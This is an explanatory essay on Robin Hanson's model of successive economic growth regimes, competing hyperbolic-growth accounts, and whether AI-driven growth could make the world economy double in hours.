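# Successive Economic Growth Regimes and Whether the Economy Could Double in Hours

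## Doubling times, growth regimes and what is being doubled

A growth regime is a long period in which economic output grows at a roughly constant rate, so that each doubling takes about as long as the one before. A common division of human history has three regimes: hunting and gathering, farming, and industry. Output grew far faster under farming than under hunting and gathering, and far faster again under industry. Some economists and forecasters have therefore asked whether a fourth regime could follow, and how fast output might grow under it. The most extreme possibility they discuss is an economy that doubles in hours.

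The usual measure is world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) estimates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that world product took more than 200,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers and about 900 years among farmers. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists more recent doublings, using figures that the economic historian Brad DeLong assembled. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years and the second about 600. Later doublings took 200, 100, 40 and 40 years. The shortest took fifteen years and ended in 1975. The next took twenty, and the one after that was on course to take more than twenty, so doubling times have stopped shortening for now.

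The world economy is growing at about 3% a year, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. In October the IMF raised its 2026 figure to 3.1%, down from 3.5% growth in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). In December the OECD forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, as reported in The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). At 3.2% a year, world output doubles in 22 years.

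The estimate that the economy could double in hours comes from extending the historical pattern by two jumps. In Hanson's account, each regime grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. One more jump of that size would shorten the doubling time to weeks, and a second would shorten it to hours. Hanson computed only the first jump in that paper, and said it was unclear how many faster regimes could follow before growth reached physical limits.

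Two questions follow: how many times output could double under a new regime before another replaced it, and whether any regime, whatever came before it, could double output in hours. A regime could last for many doublings without doubling output in hours, and the reverse is also possible. An economy that doubled every two weeks for forty doublings would grow about a trillionfold in about a year and a half, while one that doubled every six hours for a day would grow sixteenfold. But the length of a regime that doubles output in weeks affects whether one that doubles it in hours could follow, because the faster regime can't begin until the slower one ends, and the slower one may use up whatever room for growth there is.

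### Converting between growth rates and doubling times

If a quantity grows continuously at a rate g, it multiplies by e^(gt) over a time t. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

Growth rates in official forecasts compare one year's total with the last, and a yearly increase of r corresponds to a continuous rate of ln(1 + r). The difference hardly matters at 3%, where the continuous rate is 2.96%, but it matters a good deal at 100%. The doubling time is then one year by definition, whereas dividing 0.693 by 1.00 would give a little over eight months.

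| Growth rate | Doubling time | Growth in one day | Factor after a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23.4 years | 0.008% | 1.03 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 0.07% | 1.3 |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 0.19% | 2 |
| 5.1% a day | 2 weeks | 5.1% | about 70 million |
| 100% a day | 1 day | 100% | about 10^110 |
| 12.2% an hour | 6 hours | 1,500% | about 10^440 |

Six hours can stand in for "hours". An economy that doubles every six hours grows by about 12% an hour, since the sixth root of 2 is 1.122. It doubles four times a day, growing by a factor of 16, and 28 times a week, growing by a factor of about 270 million. Even an economy that doubles once a day grows by 2.9% an hour, which is about as much as the real economy grows in a year.

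The bottom entries in the last column are physically impossible, because nothing made of matter can multiply by 10^440. A doubling time of hours can therefore only describe a short burst, and a claim about such a burst is incomplete without the number of doublings. In Hanson's fit, farming raised world product by 7.6 doublings, or about 200-fold. A regime with the same number of doublings and a six-hour doubling time would last less than two days.

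### What is being doubled

When people write about very fast growth, some mean growth in world product, while others mean growth in the stock of robots and machines, the supply of power, or the number of AI systems that can do a human worker's job. These four quantities can double at different speeds and for different reasons.

World product is a flow of value, which Hanson expresses as the number of people it would support at a subsistence income. This measure suits most of history, when consumption per head barely changed and a doubling of output meant about twice as many people living about as well as their ancestors. In the last century or two, output has grown faster than population. World product adds up unlike things by their prices, so its growth also depends on how statisticians separate a rise in prices from a rise in quantity or quality. A claim that output doubles in six hours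 has to refer to the rate of production at a given moment, since a yearly total would blend the whole burst into a single figure.

Claims about self-reproducing industry (factories, machines and robots that together can make every part of themselves without human labour) are normally about the stock of robots and machines, meaning the quantity that exists at one time. National accounts count a new machine as output, but they value it at its price. If the number of robots sold doubles while the price of each halves, spending on robots stays the same. How much the extra robots add to world product then depends on what they make and how much people will pay for it.

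Power supply is the rate at which an economy can deliver energy, in watts. It figures in these arguments because it limits much else in the economy, but increasing it does not by itself increase output. A country that doubles its generating capacity and connects nothing new to it produces no more than before. Output can also grow without more power, since a more efficient machine can do the same work with less.

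The number of AI workers is the oddest of the four because it is a ratio, the available computing capacity divided by the computing one worker's job requires. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take the requirement to be 10^15 operations a second, an estimate for the human brain. At the hardware prices they use, that comes to about $15,000 per worker. If a programmer halves the computation the job requires, the number of AI workers that existing hardware can run doubles as soon as the new software is in place, with no increase in power. A claim that AI workers could double in a day may therefore be true even if the stock of machines does not grow.

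Erdil and Besiroglu also use a simple model that makes it possible to put numbers on how far a doubling carries over. Output Y depends on workers L, human and digital together, and on capital K (machines, buildings and equipment):

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here A is the level of technology, which is held fixed. Doubling the number of workers without adding capital multiplies output by 2^0.7, an increase of 62%. Doubling only the capital raises output by 23%, and doubling both doubles it. Doubling the number of AI workers has a much smaller effect while they are few. If they make up 1% of the workforce, doubling their number enlarges the workforce by 1% and raises output by 0.7%.

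This formula is fairly favorable to fast growth, because it assumes that workers can replace machines at any scale. Where a task needs workers and machines in fixed proportion, extra workers add nothing until more machines arrive. Baumol effects occur when essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back the growth of everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu treat them as one reason an economy could automate nearly all its work and still grow slowly.

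A claim about one quantity sometimes extends to the others. In the same model, part of each year's output goes into building more AI workers and more capital. Once growth settles down, workers, capital and output all grow at the same rate, so they have the same doubling time. But this holds only if the economy can build everything that production needs. Erdil and Besiroglu name land and energy among the inputs that may be hard to expand quickly, and the formula includes neither.

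Hanson writes that processes growing much faster than the economy are common, and that they nearly always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. He notes that computer hardware had grown for decades with a doubling time of one to two years, while the world economy doubled in fifteen or twenty. A sector that starts at a thousandth of world product and doubles every year would, with the rest growing at 3.2%, be as large as everything else in a little over ten years. Either it slows before then or the growth of the whole economy speeds up to match it. Hanson's new regimes are the rare instances of the second outcome, in which the new sector keeps its pace even after it has come to dominate. A short doubling time in a small sector is therefore weak evidence for a new regime. A sector that kept its speed while it grew from a small part of the economy to a large one would be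 much better evidence.

### Explosive growth is a much weaker claim

Most of the economic literature on a coming acceleration concerns growth far slower than a doubling in hours. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses "explosive growth" for growth in world product of more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu tighten the definition by requiring a year's world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count. They define output as what good statistical agencies would measure, including new kinds of products.

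Growth of 30% a year would be about ten times the present rate and unprecedented for the world as a whole, but the economy would still take 2.6 years to double. A six-hour doubling time is nearly 4,000 times shorter. An economy that doubled in hours for even a day would easily meet the definition of explosive growth, but evidence that the economy could grow by 30% a year is very weak evidence that it could double in hours.

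In the worker-and-capital model, ignoring wear and tear, the steady growth rate is proportional to the share of output that society saves and invests, multiplied by the cost of an AI worker raised to the power −0.7. With a cost of $15,000 per worker, Erdil and Besiroglu find that saving about a fifth of output, as rich countries have done before, is enough for growth of 30% a year. For output to double every six hours at the same saving rate, the cost of an AI worker would have to fall about 100,000-fold, to around fifteen cents. Even if society consumed nothing and invested all its output, the cost would have to fall below two dollars. The formula reaches such speeds only when immense numbers of nearly free workers have almost no machines to work with, and at that point it is no longer a believable description of industry.

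Erdil and Besiroglu show that explosive growth still occurs in their model, at a slightly lower rate, even if investment takes a few years to become productive. If the economy doubled every six hours, it would double four times during a one-day wait for a machine.

Some models imply that the economy could eventually double in hours. If AI can replace human labour in research as well as in production, standard theories of growth through new ideas tend to give hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Growth in these models passes 30% a year, then a doubling every day, then a doubling every hour, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson lists the prediction of infinite output among the objections to such models, and it is a reason not to take their fastest growth rates literally. The growth rate rises only because output does, so output must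 multiply many times before the doubling time shrinks to hours. The equations cannot establish whether the world has room for that much growth.

People who have studied even the weaker claim disagree about it. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against confidence in that number. In the most thorough expert survey that Davidson could find, by contrast, every respondent thought it 90% likely that output per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. That result deserves some weight, but perhaps less than it first seems to, because the organisers showed respondents growth data only for the twentieth century and did not ask them about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

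## How history was fitted as a series of regimes

Hanson's evidence for distinct regimes is a curve fitted to two million years of world product. He chose a rule for combining the regimes and looked for the growth rates and starting levels that best matched the historical record. The figures below are for two such fits and come from the May 2000 version of his paper. The abstract of the December 2000 version describes the same two fits.

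### The data

Hanson used 54 estimates of world product from two million BC to 2000. Direct estimates of output cover only the last century or two, so De Long derived almost all of the series from population estimates, using a simple relation between how fast a population grows and how much each person produces. The relation seems to hold when people are poor, as nearly everyone was until recently.

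The population figures back to 10,000 BC come mainly from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. De Long had relied on a single source from 1960 for earlier dates. Hanson replaced its figures with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

The estimate of growth in the hunting regime therefore depends on very few numbers. In an essay for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, the researcher David Roodman puts the population in 10,000 BC at four million. If that is right, the population grew 400-fold in two million years, which is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Hanson's models give almost exactly this doubling time for hunting because they have so few points to fit. The estimate for 750,000 BC lies near the same line, but three points cannot show that growth was steady between them. The genetic study behind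 the earliest figure claimed only that its evidence "cannot reject exponential growth".

The recent end of the series has a different problem, which is that its growth depends on how new kinds of goods are counted. De Long published one version that counts ordinary output and another that adds a bonus for new kinds of goods. Hanson used the version De Long preferred, which a reply under *Hyperbolic growth* identifies as the one with the bonus. Without the bonus, the doublings listed in that post come to 16-fold growth between 1900 and 1995, while Hanson's series grows 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The five extra years account for little of that gap, so the bonus roughly doubled measured growth over the century.

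### Four exponentials added together

Hanson's simpler model adds up four quantities, each growing exponentially from its own starting level:

Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + A₃·2^(t/T₃) + A₄·2^(t/T₄)

Here Y is world product, t is time, each A is a starting level and each T is a doubling time. The fastest-growing term is negligible at first but eventually exceeds all the others. Hanson chose the eight numbers that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so an estimate off by a factor of two counts equally in 5000 BC and 1950.

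The best fit has terms that double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, with an average error of 1.8%. The remaining errors are mostly waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. The average error measures only how far the curve is from the estimates, and the estimates for early dates could easily be wrong by half.

Three of the four terms are easy to identify as hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year term, the largest from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious name. Hanson thought it only slowed the change from farming to industry, because adding two exponentials makes that change more abrupt than the record shows. Leaving the term out made the fit visibly much worse, so a plain sum of the three familiar regimes does not describe the Industrial Revolution well.

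### A formula for gradual transitions

To avoid the unnamed term, Hanson combined three exponentials with a more flexible rule. Economists call it a CES combination, for constant elasticity of substitution, and use it for inputs that can partly replace one another:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The old regime is x, the new one is y, and the power a sets how sharply the new one takes over.

- At a = 1 the formula is the plain sum x + y.
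- As a goes to infinity, C becomes whichever of x and y is larger, so the growth rate switches from the old to the new in an instant.
- As a falls towards 0 the transition becomes infinitely slow. Hanson describes this case as the product x × y, with the two growth rates added together. Strictly, the formula has no finite value at 0, and the growth rate approaches the average of the two rates.

Differentiating the formula gives the growth rate at any moment:

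g = (x^a·g_x + y^a·g_y) / (x^a + y^a)

Growth is a weighted average of the old rate g_x and the new rate g_y, and the weight moves to the new rate as y overtakes x. The weight moves slowly when a is small. Hanson handled three regimes by combining hunting with farming and then combining the result with industry. This model has eight free numbers (three starting levels, three doubling times and two powers), the same as the sum. Its average error is 1.7%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than the sum's.

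| Regime | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from | Doublings of output, CES | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | none |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

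Hanson counted a regime's doublings of output by comparing world product at the end of the regime with what the earlier regimes alone would have produced by then. The industrial regime has no final count because it has not ended.

He interpreted the two powers as measures of how the regimes interacted. A power above 1 means the new way of producing mostly replaces the old, as when farmers competed with hunters for land and labour. A power below 1 means the two help each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better farming technology.

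In the fitted weighted average, growth took about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the hunting rate and the farming rate, which is under three farming doublings. The same change between the farming rate and the industrial rate takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to the 2230s, which is almost seventy industrial doublings.

Because this transition is slow, the industry term in the model overtakes the farming term only in 2020. Neither term corresponds to a sector's output, so the date does not mark when factories overtook farms. With a power of 0.094, two equal terms combine into a total about 1,600 times as large as either. By 2000, when the industry term was still the smaller one, world product was already more than 9.2 doublings (about 590-fold) above what the earlier regimes alone would have produced.

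Hanson acknowledged that the model makes sense only if much of the economy outside farming belonged to the "old" regime. He suggested that the new regime might instead be science, meaning a network of specialists who share what they learn. The evidence, which he called weak, is that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double.

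More important for any forecast, no one has ever seen the world economy double in 6.3 years. That is the doubling time growth would approach if the transition ran to completion. Industry is "over a hundred times faster" than farming only by this figure, since farming's doubling time of 909 years divided by 6.3 is 144. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson's later restatement, used the last century's doubling time of fifteen years and got a factor of about sixty. At the present doubling time of about 22 years, the factor is closer to forty. Farming, by contrast, is about 250 times faster than hunting in the CES fit. The claim that each regime grew a hundred times faster than the one before therefore holds for industry only if growth is still accelerating toward a rate it has never reached.

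### How the fits did on later data

Hanson also fitted a hyperbolic growth curve, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. It fit much worse than Hanson's own models, but those have eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has about three, so they were likely to fit better.

Forecasting is a better test than closeness of fit, because extra parameters don't automatically improve predictions of data that weren't used to fit them. Hanson refitted both of his models to the record up to 1900 and asked how much output would grow by 2000. The sum of four exponentials predicted a factor of 35, and the actual factor in his series was 37. This was a success because the industry term was not yet the largest in 1900. The CES model predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it had industry becoming dominant in about 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4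 years, close to the 6.3 years from the full record, and Hanson concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

Hanson's data stop in 2000, so later growth can be used to test his fits. In the CES fit, the industry and farming terms are equal in 2020, so growth that year is midway between farming's 0.08% a year and industry's 11%, or about 5.5%. This fit implies that output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, while the sum of four exponentials implies about 2.4-fold growth. According to Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy, output doubled over that period, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

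Some of the shortfall comes from how output is measured. Roodman's figures are ordinary output adjusted for inflation, whereas Hanson's include the bonus for new goods, which added roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in the twentieth century. Adding the same amount after 2000 would raise actual growth to about 2.3-fold, close to the prediction from the sum of four exponentials but still below the CES fit's.

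The CES fit also gets the direction of recent growth wrong, showing a rise from about 4% a year in 1965 to 5.5% in 2020. A reader's comment under *Hyperbolic growth* puts actual growth at around 6% in 1965 and around 3.5% three doublings later, and says such a fall over several doublings is apparently unprecedented. The IMF's figure of 3.1% for 2026 continues the decline. Growth in a regime with a steady doubling time of fifteen years would not have slowed either, but it would not have sped up.

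Hanson preferred the CES model, and his most striking forecasts start from its 6.3-year doubling time. But the simpler model did better on both tests. Nothing since 2000 supports the 6.3-year figure, although growth could still pick up and match the CES fit, since a four-century transition could include a few decades of slow growth.

### Continuous acceleration

Other researchers describe the same history as hyperbolic growth, a continuous acceleration with no regimes in it. The simplest version makes the growth rate depend on size:

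growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is population or output, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If B is positive, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. At B = 1 every doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250. The whole infinite series then fits into 2,000 years. The exact solution is

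y = [s × B × (t* − t)]^(−1/B)

and it reaches infinity at the date t*.

The blog post *1960* (2019) describes the usual explanation, a feedback loop in which a larger population produces more technology and better technology feeds a larger population. The loop also helps explain why world population barely rose between 2000 and 1000 BC but doubled in the fifty years to 1960.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the equation to about 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose the date tongue in cheek. As of early October 2026, that date is five weeks away, and population is not close to following the curve. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

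But the curve had described the past well. In *A world population growth model*, Taagepera (2013) found that world population followed a formula of this type for the 1,500 years up to 1900. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer extended the record to a million years and modeled the feedback loop formally. He assumed that population grew until income per person returned to a fixed subsistence level, so any gain in technology led to a larger population. He estimated B at 1.22 from data ending in 1960, just before population growth began to slow.

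*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) is the most careful attempt of this kind. It uses output instead of population, starts in 10,000 BC, and adds random shocks that feed into all later growth, so a plague or an early invention can move history by centuries. In twenty simulated histories from the same starting point, output exploded by 3000 BC in one and had not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a chance of about one in 10^69 that output never explodes. Roodman accepts that such a projection conflicts with the laws of physics.

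Most of the historical record falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what Roodman's model predicts, but he fitted the model to those same data. In a harder test, he fitted it only to data before a given date and compared its prediction with the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the four observations since 1990 were all low relative to them. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, which is roughly what believers in an industrial regime would say.

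Like the CES fit, this model matches recent decades poorly. With B at 0.55 and output becoming infinite in 2047, the formula implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, even higher than the CES fit implies. The slowdown therefore gives no reason to prefer continuous acceleration to a series of regimes.

Roodman also objects to Hanson's model on theoretical grounds. Taken literally, the model implies that industry was already growing at its full speed two million years ago and took that long to become large enough to notice. Roodman wants a theory in which the present state of an economy determines how it will change, whereas in Hanson's curves growth depends only on time. Hanson had suggested that a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Day and Walter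 built one formal theory of this kind in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*. In their model, population, technology and social infrastructure interact over several phases, and they worked out the probability of switching between phases. A theory of regimes could therefore avoid Roodman's objection, which applies to Hanson's particular equations.

### Whether the early data can settle it

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series, without the bonus for new goods, and reports that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. Hanson found three regimes in another version of that series. The two readings differ most clearly before the Industrial Revolution. Continuous acceleration implies that the growth rate rose throughout the farming era, while a farming regime implies that it stayed roughly constant.

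In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the data for that era are too poor to tell. As far as he could establish, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data were consistent with either steady exponential growth or a moderate acceleration. He also examined ancient population estimates based on radiocarbon dates, which he considered the best-grounded evidence available. These estimates were weak evidence against steady acceleration, but he thought there was about a one in three chance that they were almost completely uninformative.

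Paul Christiano, who wrote *Hyperbolic growth*, replied under Garfinkel's post with a calculation showing how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for the year 0. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, and nobody thinks the population of 10,000 BC was that small. Growth must then have sped up during the farming era. But if the estimate for the year 0 is off by half and population only doubled between then and 1500, that pace would imply 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years. This is quite believable, and the evidence for acceleration disappears. Christiano accepted that errors of this size are likely.

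Christiano did not accept that the regime model should be preferred by default. By his estimate, the farming era provides only about a third of the relevant evidence, and the much better data since 1500 show a gradual acceleration that three plain exponentials fit terribly. Hanson's own results support this, since Hanson needed either the unnamed 58-year term or an extra power to fit the same centuries. Christiano also had a simpler explanation for why history seems to have separate eras. When he fitted curves to random processes that accelerate continuously, the processes often looked like two or three exponentials joined together. He did think farming was a plausible exception. If total food is what people find plus what they make, and only the second part is growing, then growth will jump when the second part becomes large.

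Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to size (B = 1). Any B above zero still implies acceleration and eventually infinity, so evidence against B = 1 isn't evidence for regimes. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. Roodman also pointed out that claims about which curve fits better mean little without an explicit theory of the errors, because every curve fits if the errors can take any form. Hanson's fit, for example, leaves errors that move in waves of 500 to 1,500 years, whereas standard tests assume that each error is independent of the last.

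Archaeology might help where population estimates can't. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson noted that many researchers had believed in a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which would not fit a single hunting regime. Newer finds, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites, suggested gradual change instead. Hanson took this as support for his model, but continuous acceleration also predicts gradual change. He also described growth as speeding up from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, whereas in his CES fit most of the change takes place within 2,400 years.

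### Whether distinct regimes exist

Garfinkel came to think the two stories were about equally plausible. His reasons for taking regimes seriously come more from how people produced things than from growth figures. Foragers who keep moving cannot accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and planned research played almost no part in their growth. Christiano replied that a long list of differences is a poor argument for a sudden jump unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that the changes seemed to have come within the same few centuries and helped cause one another, although he found the existing explanations unsatisfying.

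If Hanson is right, history has a few periods of steady growth, and the number of doublings in each is a real quantity that one can estimate, though from only two finished examples. If acceleration is continuous, the doubling time never stays constant, so it makes no sense to count the doublings in a regime. Christiano argues in *Hyperbolic growth* that about half of history, counted in doublings instead of years, belongs to the rapid accelerations around the two revolutions, so steady growth was never the normal condition. Garfinkel considers a third possibility the most likely alternative to continuous acceleration: each era had a rough upper limit on how fast output could grow, and growth below the limit followed no simple pattern. Eras would then be real, but a typical doubling time would describe them poorly.

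The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* suggests that perfect data might show a mixture, with continuous acceleration in some periods and distinct regimes in others. That seems the safest reading. Farming societies grew far more slowly than industrial ones, and foragers more slowly still, and no plausible error in the data would reverse that order. Whether growth was steady within any of the three eras is much less certain. There are almost no data for the hunting era, and the estimates for farming are too rough to distinguish a constant rate from a rising one. In the industrial era, where the figures are good, the doubling time fell to fifteen years and then lengthened again. Hanson's doubling times of 224,000 and 909 years are best read as averages over long and perhaps uneven periods, and his 6.3 years as a projection that growth since 2000 has not supported.

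## From weeks to hours: extrapolating the next regimes

To forecast a fourth growth regime from the past three, Hanson assumed that two things stay similar from one change of regime to the next: how many times faster the new regime grows than the old one, and how many times output doubles before another regime takes over. He treated each past value as a random draw from a fixed distribution, so the past values suggest what the next might be. The forecast also assumes that a faster regime is possible, though Hanson accepted that growth might already be near its limits.

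### One step: weeks

Hanson measured each jump in speed by how many times the doubling time halved. In his CES fit, it halved 7.9 times between hunting and farming, which makes growth about 239 times faster under farming. It halved 7.2 times between farming and industry, a factor of 147. Two jumps are a very small sample, so he added an earlier one, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. Over the last 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years. Growth in the hunting era was about 158 times faster.

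Applying the three jumps to the CES fit's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

His other model, the sum of four exponentials, is far less precise. Its industrial doubling time is 15 years, and its unnamed 58-year term splits the change from farming to industry into two small jumps, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. The next doubling time could then be 0.05 years (under three weeks), 0.1 years, 1 year or 4 years.

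To date the switch, Hanson asked when industry would have gone through as many doublings as each earlier regime did.

| Model and what it counts | As many as the 58-year term | As many as farming | As many as hunting | As many as brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four, doublings of world product | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, doublings of world product | none | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
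| CES, doublings of the industry term after it becomes the largest | none | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed when Hanson published them, and no faster regime had appeared. World product has more than doubled again since then. So if regimes last for a certain number of doublings of world product, the CES fit rules out industry lasting about as many doublings as hunting or farming did, and only the brain-growth figure is left. The last row avoids this problem because its count starts only in 2020, when the industry term overtakes the farming term. Hanson offered this way of counting as an alternative but did not argue that it was better.

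He also worked out how a switch to a 2.3-week doubling time would look if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. In his example, people could first notice the change in 2041, when the growth rate rises by 6% of its usual value. By 2047, output has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, gives yearly growth rates for a similar case: 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Even at 500% a year, output would take more than four months to double.

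### Two steps: hours

Applying the rule again is simple arithmetic, but it goes beyond what Hanson proposed. He thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series of faster regimes.

Dividing 1.3 weeks by 239 gives 0.9 hours, and dividing 2.3 weeks by 147 gives 2.6 hours. Every other combination of the three jumps gives a result between these figures. If each new regime lasted eight or nine doublings, as farming and hunting did, the two-week regime would end after about four months and the next one after less than a day.

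This timetable assumes that the two-week regime reaches full speed at once. If it came in as gradually as industry did, with the same CES power of 0.094, then after nine doublings output would be doubling about every five weeks, which is less than half of full speed. Growth would take about sixteen months to rise from a tenth of full speed to that rate. A regime that began as gradually as industry and ended as early as farming would never reach the speed that Hanson's rule predicts.

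A third step gives a doubling time of between 14 seconds and about a minute, and that regime would last less than ten minutes. A fourth gives a doubling time of less than half a second. At the low end, output would double in less time than light takes to reach the other side of the Earth. Each regime is so much shorter than the one before that even an endless series would finish within months of the first switch, and output would become infinite, the same impossible result that hyperbolic growth gives. The series must therefore end, but the rule does not show whether it ends after two more regimes, one or none.

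The figure of hours also depends on which model of the past one chooses:

| Starting doubling time | Size of each jump | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES fit) | 147 to 239 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 0.9 to 2.6 hours | 14 to 64 seconds |
| 15 years (sum of four) | 3.7 to 274 | 0.05 to 4 years | 2 hours to 1 year | 23 seconds to 3.5 months |
| 22 years (present pace) | 41 | 6 months | 5 days | 3 hours |

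With the sum of four exponentials, two draws from four possible jumps can combine in sixteen ways. Only four give a doubling time under a day, and none of them uses either of the small jumps around the Industrial Revolution. The median doubling time across all sixteen is about four days.

The last row of the table assumes that the change from farming to today's growth is the jump that repeats. If T_F is the farming doubling time and T_I the industrial one, the next two doubling times are

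T₁ = T_I² / T_F

T₂ = T_I³ / T_F²

The second formula cubes the industrial doubling time, because that time sets both the starting point and the size of each jump. Twenty-two years is 3.5 times as long as 6.3 years, so using it makes the doubling time after two steps 3.5³, or about 43, times as long. A doubling time of hours after two steps therefore depends on the 6.3-year figure, and the world economy has never doubled nearly that fast.

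### Hanson on later regimes

Hanson's estimate of even the next regime changed considerably in two years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list message from June of that year, he predicted a switch within about fifty years to a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), a paper from the same month, he argued instead from the supply of and demand for investment, and said that historical trends put a switch to fast growth about a century and a half away.

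By March 2000, Hanson's message *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* gave an expected doubling time of "weeks, not years". In April, in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he called this "a fantastic and radical prediction". The abstract of his December paper gave a doubling time of days, but said that the evidence only "weakly suggests" it. The paper's conclusion also became more cautious. The May version said the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but the later version, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, said it "could see" one. The 1998 range is close to the four-exponential result and the 2000 estimates are close to the CES result, so the change of model probably explains most of the change in his estimates.

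Later versions also vary. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson wrote that growth could speed up 60- to 250-fold. Econlib (2008) quotes him as saying that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would then double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from the six-year doubling time.

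Hanson has said much less about what might follow the next regime. In his May 2000 paper, he imagined a slow successor to industry that doubled the economy every two years and ended after twenty doublings, or forty years. He thought it very likely that growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one possible next regime in detail. An em, or brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain that can do that person's work. A company can copy it as often as it likes. Hanson expects an economy of ems to double in less than a month, and their era to last a year or two. He bases the era's length on another rough pattern, that each past era contained a similar total number of people. At one doubling a month, the em era would contain twelve to twenty-four doublings, more than the hunting or farming eras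 did.

Ems could still experience a lot of history in an era this short. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that ten doublings would take ten months if the economy doubled monthly. Typical ems would run fast enough to experience at least ten centuries in that time.

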